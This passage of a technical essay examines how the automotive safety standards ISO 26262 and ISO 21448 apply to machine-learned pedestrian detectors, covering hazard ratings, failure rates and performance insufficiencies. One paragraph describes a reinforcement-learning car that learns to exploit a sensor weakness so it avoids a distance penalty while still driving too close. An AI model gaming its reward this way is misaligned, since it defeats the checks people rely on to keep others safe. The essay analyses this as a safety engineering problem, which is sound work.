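For ghost braking, suppose the car, travelling at 120 km/h, brakes at 9 metres per second squared with another car 20 metres behind. If the second driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide with a difference in speed of about 49 km/h. A driver in the first car could do little in that time, so the rating is the same whether or not the first car has a driver. The rating, ASIL C, matches what Becker and colleagues found for excessive braking by the bus's emergency-braking system, and is within the range of B to C that SAE International's guideline J2980 gives for excessive braking in light vehicles.

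The rating for a missed pedestrian changes to QM if the driver is assumed to be attentive. In the earlier example, the car was travelling at 50 km/h with the pedestrian 50 metres ahead. A driver who brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs 14 metres to stop, which leaves 2.6 seconds to start braking. An attentive driver would have braked anyway, as in a car without SMIRK, so on this view the event is controllable in general. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) likewise rates the unintentional activation of a hands-off driving function QM, because the driver remains responsible for the car.

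Some would dispute the C0 rating. Becker and colleagues rated the loss of braking in the bus's emergency-braking system at ASIL C, even though a trained driver is at the wheel. ASIL C requires controllability of C2 or C3, so they did not count on that driver to stop in time. Their view is arguable, since emergency braking is needed mainly when the driver has not noticed the danger. An analyst could define the situation as a pedestrian ahead and an inattentive driver. Exposure would then fall to E1 or E2 and controllability would rise to C3, giving ASIL A or B. With severity and exposure as in the table above, the event is rated QM at C0, ASIL B at C1, ASIL C at C2 and ASIL D at C3.

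A driverless car has to do all the braking. A pedestrian in its path is an everyday situation, and nobody inside can correct a failure to brake, so that failure is rated ASIL D.

A network that draws no box around a pedestrian can contribute to different hazards in different systems. In a system that only warns the driver, the missed detection leads to a missing alert, which Becker and colleagues rated QM. In an emergency-braking system, it leads to a loss of backup braking, and in a driverless car, it leads to the car driving into the pedestrian. A supplier who sells one trained detector for all three uses therefore cannot give it a single ASIL.

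### Safety goals

The engineers next write safety goals and derive all later safety requirements from them, as *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) explains. A goal takes the highest ASIL of the hazardous events it addresses, and the requirements derived from it inherit that level. If two sufficiently independent parts can each meet a requirement alone, engineers may assign them lower levels.

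On the illustrative ratings, SMIRK in a car with a driver has a safety goal for only one of its two errors. That goal, rated ASIL C, is that the car must not brake hard when nothing is in the way. Failing to brake for a pedestrian is rated QM, so it has no safety goal. The easiest way to reduce false braking is to raise the detector's confidence threshold, which makes it miss more pedestrians. The HARA gives engineers a reason to raise the threshold but no reason to limit the increase. SMIRK's actual requirements also allow a far higher rate of misses than of false positives.

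In a driverless car, failing to detect a pedestrian has the higher hazard rating. The engineers would have to meet both safety goals with one detector or add a second way of detecting pedestrians.

### What an ASIL demands

Engineers measure the rate of random hardware faults in failures in time (FIT), where 1 FIT is one failure in a billion hours of operation. According to *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, the target is 10 FIT for ASIL D and 100 FIT for both C and B. A million cars, each driven for 400 hours a year, would together have about four such failures a year at 10 FIT and 40 at 100 FIT. Engineers divide the target among the parts. If a control unit uses 3 of the 10 FIT, the sensors, wiring and other electronics have 7 left.

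Software has no such target because its faults are systematic. Testing cannot cover every case, and redundancy helps less than with hardware because independent teams that write the same program tend to make the same mistakes. ISO 26262 therefore regulates how engineers develop software. According to Salay and colleagues, Part 6 lists methods in tables and rates each one for each ASIL as highly recommended, recommended, or neither recommended nor discouraged. In the table on handling errors, for example, the only mechanism highly recommended at ASIL C is graceful degradation, which keeps the system's most important functions and gives up others. At ASIL D, independent parallel redundancy is also highly recommended.

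An assessor therefore asks for evidence that the team used suitable methods, not for a measured error rate. The main exception is the argument that a component is *proven in use*, which requires a field record with an incident rate below 1 FIT for ASIL D, 10 for C, 100 for B or 1,000 for A.

A pedestrian detector can have both kinds of fault. A flipped memory cell that corrupts one of the network's weights is a random hardware fault and counts towards the target, but a poor weight produced by training does not. Errors that do not count can be far more frequent. Suppose SMIRK's radar flags one harmless object per hour of driving and the network judges a single image of it. At the permitted false positive rate of 0.1%, the car would brake unnecessarily once in 1,000 hours, or 1,000,000 FIT. That is 10,000 times the hardware target for ASIL C, but the standard does not require this comparison.

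### Controllability when nobody is driving

For most hazardous events in an ordinary car, the driver is best placed to prevent the harm. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* predicts that controllability will rise to C3 for most events from Level 3 upwards, because the person in the car may be blind, disabled or untrained. Of the 12 combinations of severity and exposure in the table, three lead to an ASIL at C1 and nine at C3. With most events in the upper half of the scale, the rating is less useful for deciding which to tackle first.

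The intermediate levels are harder to rate because the rating depends on what engineers assume about a driver who is supposed to be watching. Brewer, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic Automated Lane Centering System*, treat a disengaged driver as a possible foreseeable misuse, particularly at Level 2, and note that the ASIL of some hazards depends on the level of automation. The 2.6 seconds in the pedestrian example are enough for a driver who is looking at the road, but perhaps not for one who has been reading a message. Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid think automation makes it harder to rely on human control as a primary means of mitigating hazards. They propose a model of the driving task that extends controllability to highly automated driving and have tried it on three existing driver-assistance systems.

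ISO's definition of controllability also includes the reactions of people outside the car. A driver behind may brake, and a pedestrian may jump back. But these reactions are a weak basis for a lower controllability class. In a scenario that Graubohm and colleagues analysed for a driverless city car, a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction and waits at the centre line for the car to pass. Waiting is sensible, but if the car then fails to slow down or steers the wrong way, the pedestrian may not have time to do anything else.

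Becker and colleagues note that an external measure may improve the controllability rating if it is independent of the item. A separate radar-based braking system might qualify. If the same system were part of the item, it would be one of the item's own safety mechanisms, which engineers must ignore when they rate the hazard. A manufacturer could therefore lower an ASIL by redrawing the boundary of the item, without changing the car.

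## What ISO 26262 presumes about the parts of a vehicle

ISO 26262 does not say that it applies only to parts that do not learn. The case for reading it that way rests on its definitions and on the work it asks of engineers. It comes down to five premises:

1. Engineers specify the behaviour of each part before they build it.
2. A part departs from its specification because of a fault, which engineers can find and remove, or at least detect in the running car.
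3. Software that meets its specification does not fail at a rate.
4. Software consists of small, stable units that engineers can trace to safety requirements.
5. An item that does what its designers intended is safe.

Much of this debate predates the 2018 edition. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) held six workshops with Swedish vehicle companies about neural networks for perception, and concluded that ISO 26262 "largely contravenes the nature" of such networks. In the summer of 2017 they also surveyed 49 practitioners, 20 of them from the car industry. Twenty-nine said their organisation considered checking learned features particularly difficult, and only 10 thought it was well prepared. Borg and colleagues expected that closing the gap would probably require new standards, not just amendments to ISO 26262. ISO/PAS 8800, which followed six years later, has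 elements of both a new standard and an amendment.

### Specifying behaviour in advance

Engineers who follow ISO 26262 refine each safety goal into functional requirements, then technical ones, and finally hardware and software requirements. They check every step against the one before. At the lowest level, Part 6 of the standard requires the specification of a software unit to describe the unit's behaviour in enough detail for a programmer to implement it.

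In *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (2012), Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues questioned whether engineers can refine safety goals into testable requirements for a system that interprets traffic. Every refinement relies on a model of the world. Suppose the goal is that an emergency brake must not activate unintentionally. Engineers might make this testable by requiring that the car not brake when it has detected no obstacle. They then have to specify what an obstacle looks like to a radar. A drinks can or a manhole cover can return a signal much like a car's, so a system that follows its specification exactly may still brake for either.

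This problem is older than machine learning. Airbag designers commonly define an accident as acceleration above some threshold. In a case that reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice in 2009, a pothole produced the same acceleration and set off the airbag, which led to an accident. According to Spanfelner and colleagues, the cause was not an implementation error.

They nevertheless see a difference between the airbag and object recognition. The airbag's designers start with a complete rule and can study its errors, which occur only in a narrow band of accelerations. For object recognition, the designers have only samples, and even thousands of hours of labelled driving do not specify the correct output for images outside the sample. Training determines how the system handles those images, but only after the engineers have chosen a type of model and written much of the software.

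One illustration uses a set of points that lie on a sine wave. A straight line can fit the points well, but no slope will make it follow the wave elsewhere. Passing a test on the samples therefore shows that the model fits the samples, not that the car meets its safety goals.

According to Salay and colleagues, engineers can state that a component must identify pedestrians, and they can trace this requirement to a hazard. They can also specify what the training data should contain and, as software testers already do, use coverage of the possible inputs as a substitute for completeness. But they have no rule that decides, for any image, whether it shows a pedestrian. Such a rule may be impossible to write. Salay and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that rules only partly capture human categories like this one and that people also need examples. If so, machine learning may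 be the only practical way to build a pedestrian detector, and a standard that required a complete specification would exclude the function.

A partial specification is still possible. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, propose that engineers write down the strongest one they can find. For a detector F that answers yes or no to an image I, it can contain three kinds of condition:

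- **Necessary:** if F(I) = yes, then I meets the condition. A pedestrian is less than 8 feet (2.4 metres) tall.
- **Sufficient:** if I meets the condition, then F(I) = yes. A standing figure with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs is a pedestrian. (The condition is not necessary, because a person in a wheelchair is a pedestrian too.)
- **Invariant:** F(g(I)) = F(I), where g is a change that should make no difference, such as moving the picture one pixel to the right or adding snow.

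Each condition covers an unlimited number of images, whereas a training set is finite. Engineers can use the conditions to generate extra training data or to check the detector's output while the car is driving. But the network must still learn most of what distinguishes a pedestrian from other objects, since a litter bin, for example, is also less than 8 feet tall. The sufficient condition also has what Salay and Czarnecki call a grounding problem, because it relies on the terms "head" and "leg", which are no easier to define in pixels than "pedestrian".

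They also want engineers to justify using machine learning at all. If a safety requirement can be specified completely, a programmer should implement it. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" cannot be, but it can be replaced by "detect obstacles within 10 metres", which can, because a car that avoids every obstacle also avoids every pedestrian. In the emergency-braking function SMIRK, radar already finds obstacles, and the network stops the car from braking fully for a traffic cone. Replacing the requirement would remove the network, so SMIRK would miss fewer pedestrians but produce more ghost braking, which is the error with the higher rating when a driver is at the wheel.

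The premise is therefore false for a pedestrian detector and not quite true for an airbag. Spanfelner and colleagues concluded that if ISO 26262 excluded harm from imperfect models of the world, it would also have to exclude airbags and stability control to be consistent, and would become "largely useless". They wanted the second edition to cover such harm, but ISO dealt with it in a separate standard, ISO 21448.

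### Tracing errors to faults

The software methods in Part 6 all deal with faults. Salay and Czarnecki sort the methods into good practices that prevent faults, verification and testing that find them, and fault tolerance that stops the remaining ones from causing failures. When a neural network misses a pedestrian, it is not obvious that there is any fault for these methods to address.

Salay and colleagues criticize ISO 26262, but they think the failures of learned components fit the standard as it stands. A neural network can have faults in its layout, its learning algorithm or its training data, but these faults can only make it give wrong outputs more often. Ordinary software also mostly fails by giving a wrong output for some input, so the standard's failure analysis needs no change.

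Salay and colleagues apply the ISO 26262 definition of a hazard even to strange behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. A car trained this way, with a penalty for driving too close to others, might learn to exploit a weakness in its sensors that keeps it from registering the distance. It would then avoid the penalty while still driving too close. Salay and colleagues consider the result an ordinary ISO 26262 hazard because it is caused by a fault in the reward function.

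This argument does not account for all of a learned component's errors. If faults raise the error rate, a component without faults must already have one, and Salay and colleagues themselves say that engineers have to expect periodic failures from any learned component. A team could collect good data, choose a suitable network, train it correctly and still have a detector that misses some pedestrians. Calling the finite training set a fault would mean that every learned component has a fault nobody can remove.

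Even where there is a real defect, it may have no single location. *AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) discusses evidence that standard detectors find pedestrians with light skin more reliably than those with dark skin. The cause may be bias introduced when the engineers collected or prepared the images, the formula that measures errors during training, or the measures the engineers used to judge the model. Each cause calls for a different repair, and the retrained network may miss people whom the old one found. By contrast, a programmer who corrects one line of code can usually tell which other parts of the program depend on it.

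Spanfelner and colleagues explain why engineers disagree about whether there is a fault. In software design terms, any program that handles the sample data correctly is correct, so there is no systematic error. But there is a systematic error when the program is judged against the safety goal, because the samples or the type of model were inadequate. Either reading is possible because ISO does not define the term "design intent".

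The remaining option is to detect wrong outputs while the car is driving. Conventional monitoring software uses rules to detect faults such as a crashed program. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020), in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that predicting when a network is wrong is a different kind of task. The network's confidence score is a poor guide, because it can be high even when the output is wrong, on images unlike those the network was trained on. Running the network many times with small random changes and measuring how much the outputs vary gives a better estimate. One implementation for a steering network needed 128 runs for each estimate. At SMIRK's ten images a second, that would be 1,280 runs a second.

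Participants in the Swedish workshops preferred a safety cage like SMIRK's, but one that switches to conventional software when it rejects an image. Borg and colleagues cite an earlier proposal by Heckemann and others to give such a cage the high ASIL and develop the complicated function behind it under ordinary quality management. This would partly preserve the premise, since engineers would only need to specify and verify the cage. The cage helps with unfamiliar images, but a network can also miss a pedestrian in an ordinary street scene that closely resembles its training data. A cage that detects only novelty would accept that image.

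### Software and failure rates

Salay and Czarnecki accept that conventional software also has an error rate, in the sense that it has bugs. ISO 26262 relies on rigorous development to keep the resulting risk acceptable.

Part 6 requires unit tests to show that the software achieves its specified functionality, which is difficult for a learned component. Salay and Czarnecki take this to mean that, at every ASIL, each failed test is serious and needs careful assessment. A very low failure rate is acceptable for hardware because nobody can eliminate random failures, but a programmer can eliminate every error on a known input. A detector that just meets SMIRK's limit of 7% could miss 70 of 1,000 test pedestrians, leaving engineers with 70 failures to explain. They could add the 70 images to the training data, and the next version might detect all of these people, but the images would no longer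 be an independent test.

Participants in the Swedish workshops asked whether engineers could treat a network's misclassifications as hardware failures, and whether ISO's target values for hardware would then apply. This would at least let engineers accept some errors, but it has two difficulties.

One difficulty is the amount of evidence needed. The hardware target for ASIL C allows one failure in 10 million hours. Even if testers observe no failures, they need about 30 million hours to be 95% confident that the true rate is below the target, which is a year's driving for 75,000 cars at 400 hours each. A retrained network is a different component, so the earlier hours would provide little evidence about it.

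A network with fixed weights also produces the same output for the same image every time, so its errors are not random like hardware faults, and a second copy will fail to detect the same pedestrian. The only randomness is in what the car encounters on the road.

Salay and colleagues therefore recommend using redundant detectors with different models and training sets, and treating disagreement between them as a sign of an error. If two detectors each missed 7% of pedestrians independently, both would miss about 0.5% of them. The real figure is likely to be higher, because a pedestrian half hidden behind a van is hard for both to detect.

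Spanfelner and colleagues had argued for explicit failure rates in 2012. In their view, ISO 26262 confines probability to hardware because engineers have plenty of data on hardware failures and none that they commonly accept for functions that depend on interpreting a scene. For a camera-based assistance function, they propose the following steps:

1. List the factors that disturb recognition, such as particular lighting conditions.
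2. Build a set of tests that combines these factors according to how often they occur on the road, leaving out combinations that are rare enough.
3. Run the camera system on the tests and measure how often it reports an object that is not there.
4. Describe the rest of the processing statistically, to estimate how often such an error would lead the car to violate a safety goal.
5. Compare the estimate, with its level of confidence, to an accepted rate.
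6. Go on monitoring violations after the car is on sale.

The accepted error rate is the method's weak point, because Spanfelner and colleagues would let each manufacturer set its own at first and hope that the industry later agrees on a common figure. Choosing the factors also takes judgement, since the tests leave out any condition that nobody listed. Still, this is the premise on which ISO 26262 and learned components conflict most plainly, and counting errors at least addresses the conflict. The method would not require a new definition of a hazard, because the current one does not mention rates, and a car's failure to brake is the same hazard however often the network causes it.

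### Small and stable units

In Part 6, software is a hierarchy of components, the smallest of which are units. Engineers are supposed to limit the size of each component and give it one coherent purpose, so that an assessor can understand the whole by understanding the parts.

Salay and colleagues counted 75 software techniques in Part 6, of which 34 apply at unit level. They then asked which of the 34 would still work if a trained model took the place of a programmed unit:

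| Result | Example | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Applies directly | Testing with values at the edge of the permitted range | The tester does not need to look inside |
| Applies directly | Fault injection, which means deliberately damaging the software to see what happens | The tester can break links in the network or change its weights |
| Needs adapting | Walk-through, in which a reviewer follows the program step by step | A reviewer cannot read a network |
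| Does not apply | Using each variable name only once | A trained model has no equivalent |

About 40% of the 34 techniques, or roughly 14, do not apply at all. The rest apply directly or with adaptation. This split makes the fit look slightly better than it is, because the highly recommended techniques that apply directly are mostly recommended for the lower ASILs, where the risk is lower.

The 40% is also partly a result of how ISO wrote Part 6. Many of the techniques assume a language such as C or Java, and Salay and colleagues note that these techniques would also obstruct other mature styles of programming. They suggest that ISO state what each technique is for. For example, the rule about variable names exists to prevent confusion that could hide bugs, so the standard could ask for accepted ways of making software clear and let engineers choose among them. That requirement would be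 relevant to large neural networks, but engineers could not meet it because nobody has an accepted way of making such a network clear.

In their follow-up report, Salay and Czarnecki count 83 methods. Their list includes eight coding guidelines, which would account for the difference. They also calculate how much verification and testing would survive if engineers lacked either a specification or software that a person can interpret. A highly recommended method counts twice as much as a recommended one, and the results are averages over the four ASILs:

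| What the engineers have | Verification methods still usable | Testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable software, no specification | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, software that nobody can interpret | 26% | 97% |

A pedestrian detector has no complete specification and is hard to interpret, so engineers can use at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods on it, unless they find substitutes such as the partial specifications described above.

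Some methods can still be applied to a neural network but no longer serve their purpose. Under Part 6, testers measure how much of the code their tests have run, since in a conventional program a line that never runs may hide a mistake. A neural network puts every image through much the same sequence of arithmetic, so a handful of images can run nearly all the code. Spanfelner and colleagues remark that such tests show that neurons behave like neurons and allow no conclusion about the safety goals. The Swedish workshops did not settle how much coverage of a network would be sufficient, or whether a network is a unit or a component. Researchers have since proposed measures that count how many of a network's neurons the tests activate.

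All of this assumes that the network is one part among others. In end-to-end driving, a single network does everything from processing sensor input to producing driving commands, and Salay and colleagues say that units in the usual sense no longer exist. Such a network arguably still has parts, even if nobody designed them. Mohseni and colleagues cite a technique that highlights which areas of an image influence the output. It showed that a network trained only to steer had learned to respond to lanes, road edges and parked vehicles.

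Salay and colleagues had already considered this kind of reply. They argued that because training is unstable, an assessor cannot rely on finding the same structure in the next version. They added that end-to-end learning can sometimes need exponentially more training data. In 2017 they advised that ISO 26262 should allow machine learning only inside individual components. The follow-up report excluded end-to-end systems from its scope.

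The modular architecture that was still predominant in January 2026 fits this advice. Ullrich and colleagues write that if the interfaces are fixed and each module meets its specification, a manufacturer can update one module without rechecking the entire system.

Ullrich and colleagues also describe a development that weakens the premise in modular cars. In older designs, the software first predicts what other road users will do and then plans a path. In newer designs, prediction and planning influence each other. For example, whether a driver in the next lane makes room depends on whether the car signals and begins to move over, and whether the car should move over depends on what that driver will do. Because of this circular dependence, the car can do something undesirable even when every value passed between the modules is permissible. Checking the modules one by one is therefore not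 enough, even though an assessor could still name each one.

ISO/PAS 8800 has two annexes on these questions. Annex C, about seven pages long, is an "ISO 26262 gap analysis for ML", and the three-page Annex F covers the "identification of software units within NN-based systems" (NN means neural network). Both are informative, so they offer guidance but impose no requirements. The document's free preview gives only the annexes' titles. The title of Annex F suggests that ISO wants engineers to keep working with software units when a system contains neural networks, but it doesn't specify whether a unit would be a whole network, a layer or the conventional code around it.

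The introduction to ISO/PAS 8800 mentions AI technologies for which applying ISO 26262 is sufficient. How far a learned component departs from ISO 26262's premises evidently depends on the type of model and what it does.

### Intended behaviour and safety

The pothole case shows that an item can do what its designers specified and still hurt somebody. This is consistent with ISO 26262, which covers only functional safety and leaves other risks to other rules. The fifth premise, read as a claim about safety in general, is therefore stronger than the standard requires. A weaker premise is enough, that malfunctions are the part of the risk that warrants a procedure of this kind.

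Schnitzer and colleagues call the ISO 26262 definition of a hazard appropriate for road vehicles because risk there usually comes from subsystems that do not function properly. They make this point briefly and without accident data, in a paper about managing AI risks in any industry that uses a power grid as its worked example. In the next paragraph they add that such definitions are not immediately suitable for AI systems, and mention that the SOTIF standard appeared as carmakers adopted more AI. Their defence of the definition therefore seems to apply to vehicles made of conventional parts.

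Some writers use *AI hazard* to mean an underlying cause of a system's inability to maintain its intended functionality, such as biased training data. Under ISO 26262, biased data would at most be a fault, and the hazard would be what the car does as a result. In the Swedish survey, a manager from the aerospace industry used the word even more loosely: "If the classifier is wrong, then it becomes a hazard". An engineer who brought either usage into a hazard analysis would lose the short, vehicle-level list of hazards that the ISO definition makes possible.

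Salay and colleagues want ISO to widen its definition of hazard because of how driver assistance can affect drivers. When it works well, people can overestimate what the car can do and stop watching the road. They may also lose the skill to step in when the car needs them. Salay and colleagues think it may be too simple to treat this as reasonably foreseeable misuse, which ISO 26262 already requires engineers to address, because a driver's abilities can decline without any misuse. They would include harm from complex interactions between people and the vehicle even when the system has not malfunctioned. Koopman and Widen later went further and proposed a definition that does not refer to malfunction.

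A programmed lane-keeping function that works well could also make drivers complacent, but learned components make the problem more pressing because they allow more capable assistance. Complacency also affects hazards that the standard does cover. If an analyst assumes an inattentive driver and treats inattention as rare, SMIRK's failure to brake for a pedestrian is rated ASIL A or B. If drivers come to trust the system and look away so often that the exposure class rises to E4, the same failure in the same car is rated ASIL D.

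ISO 26262 rates hazards caused by malfunctions. An analyst who foresees that drivers will become less attentive when they rely on a lane-keeping function can correct the rating for a malfunction of that function. But the standard has nothing to rate if a driver relies on the function, looks down at a phone, and hits a child while the function is correctly keeping the car in its lane.

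## How ISO 21448 extends the definition to performance limits

ISO 21448 covers systems that have to interpret their surroundings and can cause harm without a fault. For example, a driver may rely on a working lane-keeping function, look down at a phone and hit a child. ISO (2022) writes in the standard's introduction that ISO 26262 "assumes that the intended functionality is safe" and deals with faults that make a system deviate from it. Even without such faults, a system may perceive the environment wrongly, cope badly with unusual conditions or make decisions that people do not expect. ISO considers these causes particularly relevant to machine learning.

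### The two definitions

| Standard | Definition of a hazard |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | "potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour of the item" |
| ISO 21448 | "potential source of harm caused by the hazardous behaviour at the vehicle level" |

ISO 21448 replaces "malfunctioning" with "hazardous", so engineers no longer compare the behaviour with the design intent. A car that fails to brake for a pedestrian at night behaves hazardously even if its designers specified braking only in daylight, so the designers cannot shorten the list of hazards by specifying less. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) notes that the hazard analysis in ISO 21448 explicitly goes beyond the operational design domain, the conditions in which the function is supposed to work.

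ISO 21448 also replaces "of the item" with "at the vehicle level". Under ISO 26262, whether an unnecessary full stop is a malfunction can depend on where engineers draw the item's boundary. With the new wording, the stop is a hazard regardless of that boundary. ISO deleted the note that gave the general definition, "potential source of harm".

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that ISO 21448 adopts the ISO 26262 definitions of risk and safety and adds a new term, SOTIF. ISO defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards that result from functional insufficiencies, with harm still limited to people.

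Neither standard defines "hazardous behaviour", which leaves a gap in the new wording. In *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) tried to work out the term's meaning from the diagrams in ISO 21448. The diagrams show it as behaviour that may lead to a hazard and that results from a functional insufficiency activated by a triggering condition. But the definitions of all three terms rely on "hazardous behaviour", so the explanation is circular. Putze and colleagues would return to the general definition of a hazard and define hazardous behaviour as behaviour of the functionality that can lead to one. Both definitions would then depend on the definition of harm, and the definition of SOTIF would still contain the limit on causes.

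Engineers can partly fill the gap themselves, because ISO allows an acceptance criterion to consist of physical parameters that define when a behaviour counts as hazardous. For example, if a lane-keeping function makes an unwanted steering correction, they might compare the sideways push with that of a gust of wind, which drivers are known to handle. This is workable, but it leaves the manufacturer to decide much of what "hazard" means.

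ISO 21448 also does not cover everything that ISO 26262 leaves out. It applies where safety depends on how well the car understands its situation using complex sensors and algorithms, and ISO does not intend it for established systems such as airbags and stability control. It therefore still excludes the airbag that a pothole set off and brakes whose designers specified too little deceleration. The boundary between the standards is less clear for learned components, since ISO concedes that one could interpret functional insufficiencies as systematic faults.

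### Functional insufficiencies, triggering conditions and misuse

A functional insufficiency can be either of two things:

- An **insufficiency of specification** is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour. ISO's example is an adaptive cruise control whose specification of the following distance is incomplete, so that the car drives too close to the one ahead.
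- A **performance insufficiency** is a limit of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour, such as the limited range of a sensor.

In both cases the insufficiency has an effect only when it is activated by a **triggering condition**, a specific condition of a driving scenario that starts the system's dangerous reaction. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency-braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The performance insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy. The triggering condition is whatever led to the mistake, which could be the angle of the sun on the sign rather than the sign alone.

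A technical limit counts as a functional insufficiency only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour. Every camera has a limited range, for example, but this is harmless in a car that drives slowly enough to stop within that range. Until engineers have established that a limit contributes to hazardous behaviour, ISO 21448 calls it a "potential" functional insufficiency.

Misuse means using a system in a way its manufacturer did not intend, for example out of overconfidence in what it can do. ISO excludes deliberate alterations and attempts to cause harm. Direct misuse can cause the hazardous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a motorway function in town and the car runs a stop sign. ISO treats this as a potential triggering condition. Indirect misuse makes the outcome worse without causing the behaviour. For example, a driver who falls asleep while using a hands-free Level 2 function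 can no longer correct its steering errors.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019), the withdrawn first version of the standard, listed foreseeable misuse as a source of hazards separate from functional insufficiencies. The 2022 edition expands the definition of functional insufficiency to include a system's inability to prevent foreseeable indirect misuse, or to detect it and limit its effects.

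This is how the standard covers the driver with the phone. The lane-keeping function steers correctly, but its first insufficiency is that it does not detect that nobody is watching the road. According to ISO, harm that involves indirect misuse typically requires a second insufficiency, which produces the hazardous behaviour. Here the second would have to be in the specification, which does not provide for braking when a child is in the lane. An analyst could object that braking was never the function's task, and the definitions do not settle this because ISO has not defined hazardous behaviour.

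### From dark clothing to a collision

Suppose SMIRK's pedestrian detector learned from few images of people in dark clothing. In the terms of ISO 21448, a collision comes about as follows:

1. The network detects people in dark clothing poorly when the light is low. This is a performance insufficiency of an element, and it has been present since the car left the factory.
2. At dusk, a pedestrian in a dark coat steps onto the road. This is the triggering condition.
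3. The network returns no box for the pedestrian. ISO calls such a result an *output insufficiency*.
4. The car does not brake, which is the hazardous behaviour. The resulting hazard is that the car may run into somebody.
5. The pedestrian is in the car's path and the car is travelling at 50 km/h. The hazard and this situation together make a hazardous event.
6. The driver does not see the pedestrian in time either, and the pedestrian cannot get out of the way.
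7. The car hits the pedestrian, who is injured. This is the harm.

In the ISO 26262 example, a cracked solder joint in one car leads to a weak brake. A performance limit is present in every car of the model, and the only element of chance is what each car encounters on the road. ISO 21448 therefore considers the probability of encountering the triggering condition, in addition to severity, exposure and controllability. Putze and colleagues call this factor *occurrence* and criticise ISO for describing it in a note without defining it. They also point out that the definition of exposure, which ISO took over unchanged, still refers to a "failure mode", although SOTIF concerns systems that have not failed.

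The pedestrian matters twice in this chain, first to the network and then as the person in danger. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, separate these roles in STEAM, a refinement of ISO's causal model. They sort the conditions of a scenario by two properties:

| Condition | Changes what the camera records | Changes whether a failure to brake does harm |
|---|---|---|
| A pedestrian in the car's path | Yes | Yes |
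| Dark clothing | Yes | No |
| A slippery road surface | No | Yes |

The distinction saves engineers work. They have to consider the pedestrian and the road surface to estimate how bad a failure to brake would be, but they have to consider the coat only when they look for the cause.

### Insufficiencies of the element and of the vehicle

An insufficiency can lie in the behaviour specified for the whole car or in one of its parts. If SMIRK's designers had specified that it brake only when a pedestrian was one second away, it would hit people even with a perfect detector. That would be an insufficiency at vehicle level. The network's weakness in detecting people in dark clothing is an insufficiency at element level.

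Czarnecki and Kuwajima's analysis method, MoSAFE, uses simulation to distinguish flaws in the specified behaviour from errors in the software that carries it out. Engineers first give the simulated car perfect information about its surroundings. If it still crashes, the specified behaviour is at fault. If it does not, they interrupt or weaken the correct behaviour until the car crashes, then work backwards through the software to find which errors in each part would have the same effect.

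In the paper's example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches a stationary vehicle. It should brake gently and stop 5 metres short, which takes 15 seconds, or 150 camera frames at ten frames per second. If something briefly interrupts the braking, the car can compensate by braking harder afterwards. Interruptions can cause a collision only if they total about 2 seconds or more, so missing fewer than 19 of the 150 frames is harmless. Interruptions totalling up to 2.29 seconds cause at worst a collision in severity class S0, which involves no injuries. Above 3.57 seconds, the worst case is S3, in which survival is uncertain.

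Czarnecki and Kuwajima also tested the method on real driving software in a detailed simulator, where braking took at most 56 frames. Their model predicted that the software would tolerate up to 16 missed frames. They then ran 100 simulations for each number of missed frames, suppressing the detections at the worst moment. The car never crashed with 23 missed frames, but it crashed in 17% of runs with 24 and in every run with 27. The prediction was conservative because the model assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as it could whenever it failed to detect the obstacle. This is a single simulated scenario, but it shows that a few more missed frames can take the car from no collisions to a collision in every run.

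The same reasoning applies to SMIRK. In the earlier example, the car had 2.6 seconds to start braking. The network can therefore miss the pedestrian in about 25 successive images without causing a collision, leaving aside processing delays. If each image had an independent 7% chance of a miss, the probability of 26 misses in a row would be about 1 in 10³⁰. So in practice, a collision requires a cause of misses that persists across images, such as a dark coat.

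SMIRK's requirements allow the detector to miss a person more than once in up to 1% of five-image sequences. A detector could meet this limit even if all its failing sequences showed people in dark coats, whom it would then miss for seconds at a time. A requirement that limits long runs of misses would address safety more directly.

ISO 21448 calls for engineers to identify the triggering conditions. Czarnecki and Kuwajima think this may be neither feasible nor necessary for a neural network. A network may miss an object because of the background, or because of image noise that nobody can describe. To prove the cause, engineers would need a second image that differs only in the suspected cause, and they may have no way to make one. Czarnecki and Kuwajima would rather divide the expected driving conditions into classes, measure the rate of dangerous error sequences in each, and add up the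 results. This avoids the search for causes, but somebody still has to choose the classes, which was also the problem with the tests that Spanfelner and colleagues proposed. If nobody thinks of clothing, the average for dusk will hide a higher error rate for people in dark coats.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 divides scenarios according to whether engineers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. Examples for a pedestrian detector might be:

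| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | A dark coat at dusk, once testers have found the weakness | A pedestrian crossing in daylight |
| **Unknown** | A carnival costume that nobody thought to test | Countless ordinary scenes that nobody has described |

Engineers test the system to discover unknown scenarios, and change it so that hazardous scenarios become harmless. Mohseni and colleagues connect unknown hazardous scenarios to images unlike the training data. ISO 21448 requires engineers to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, not to eliminate every hazardous scenario.

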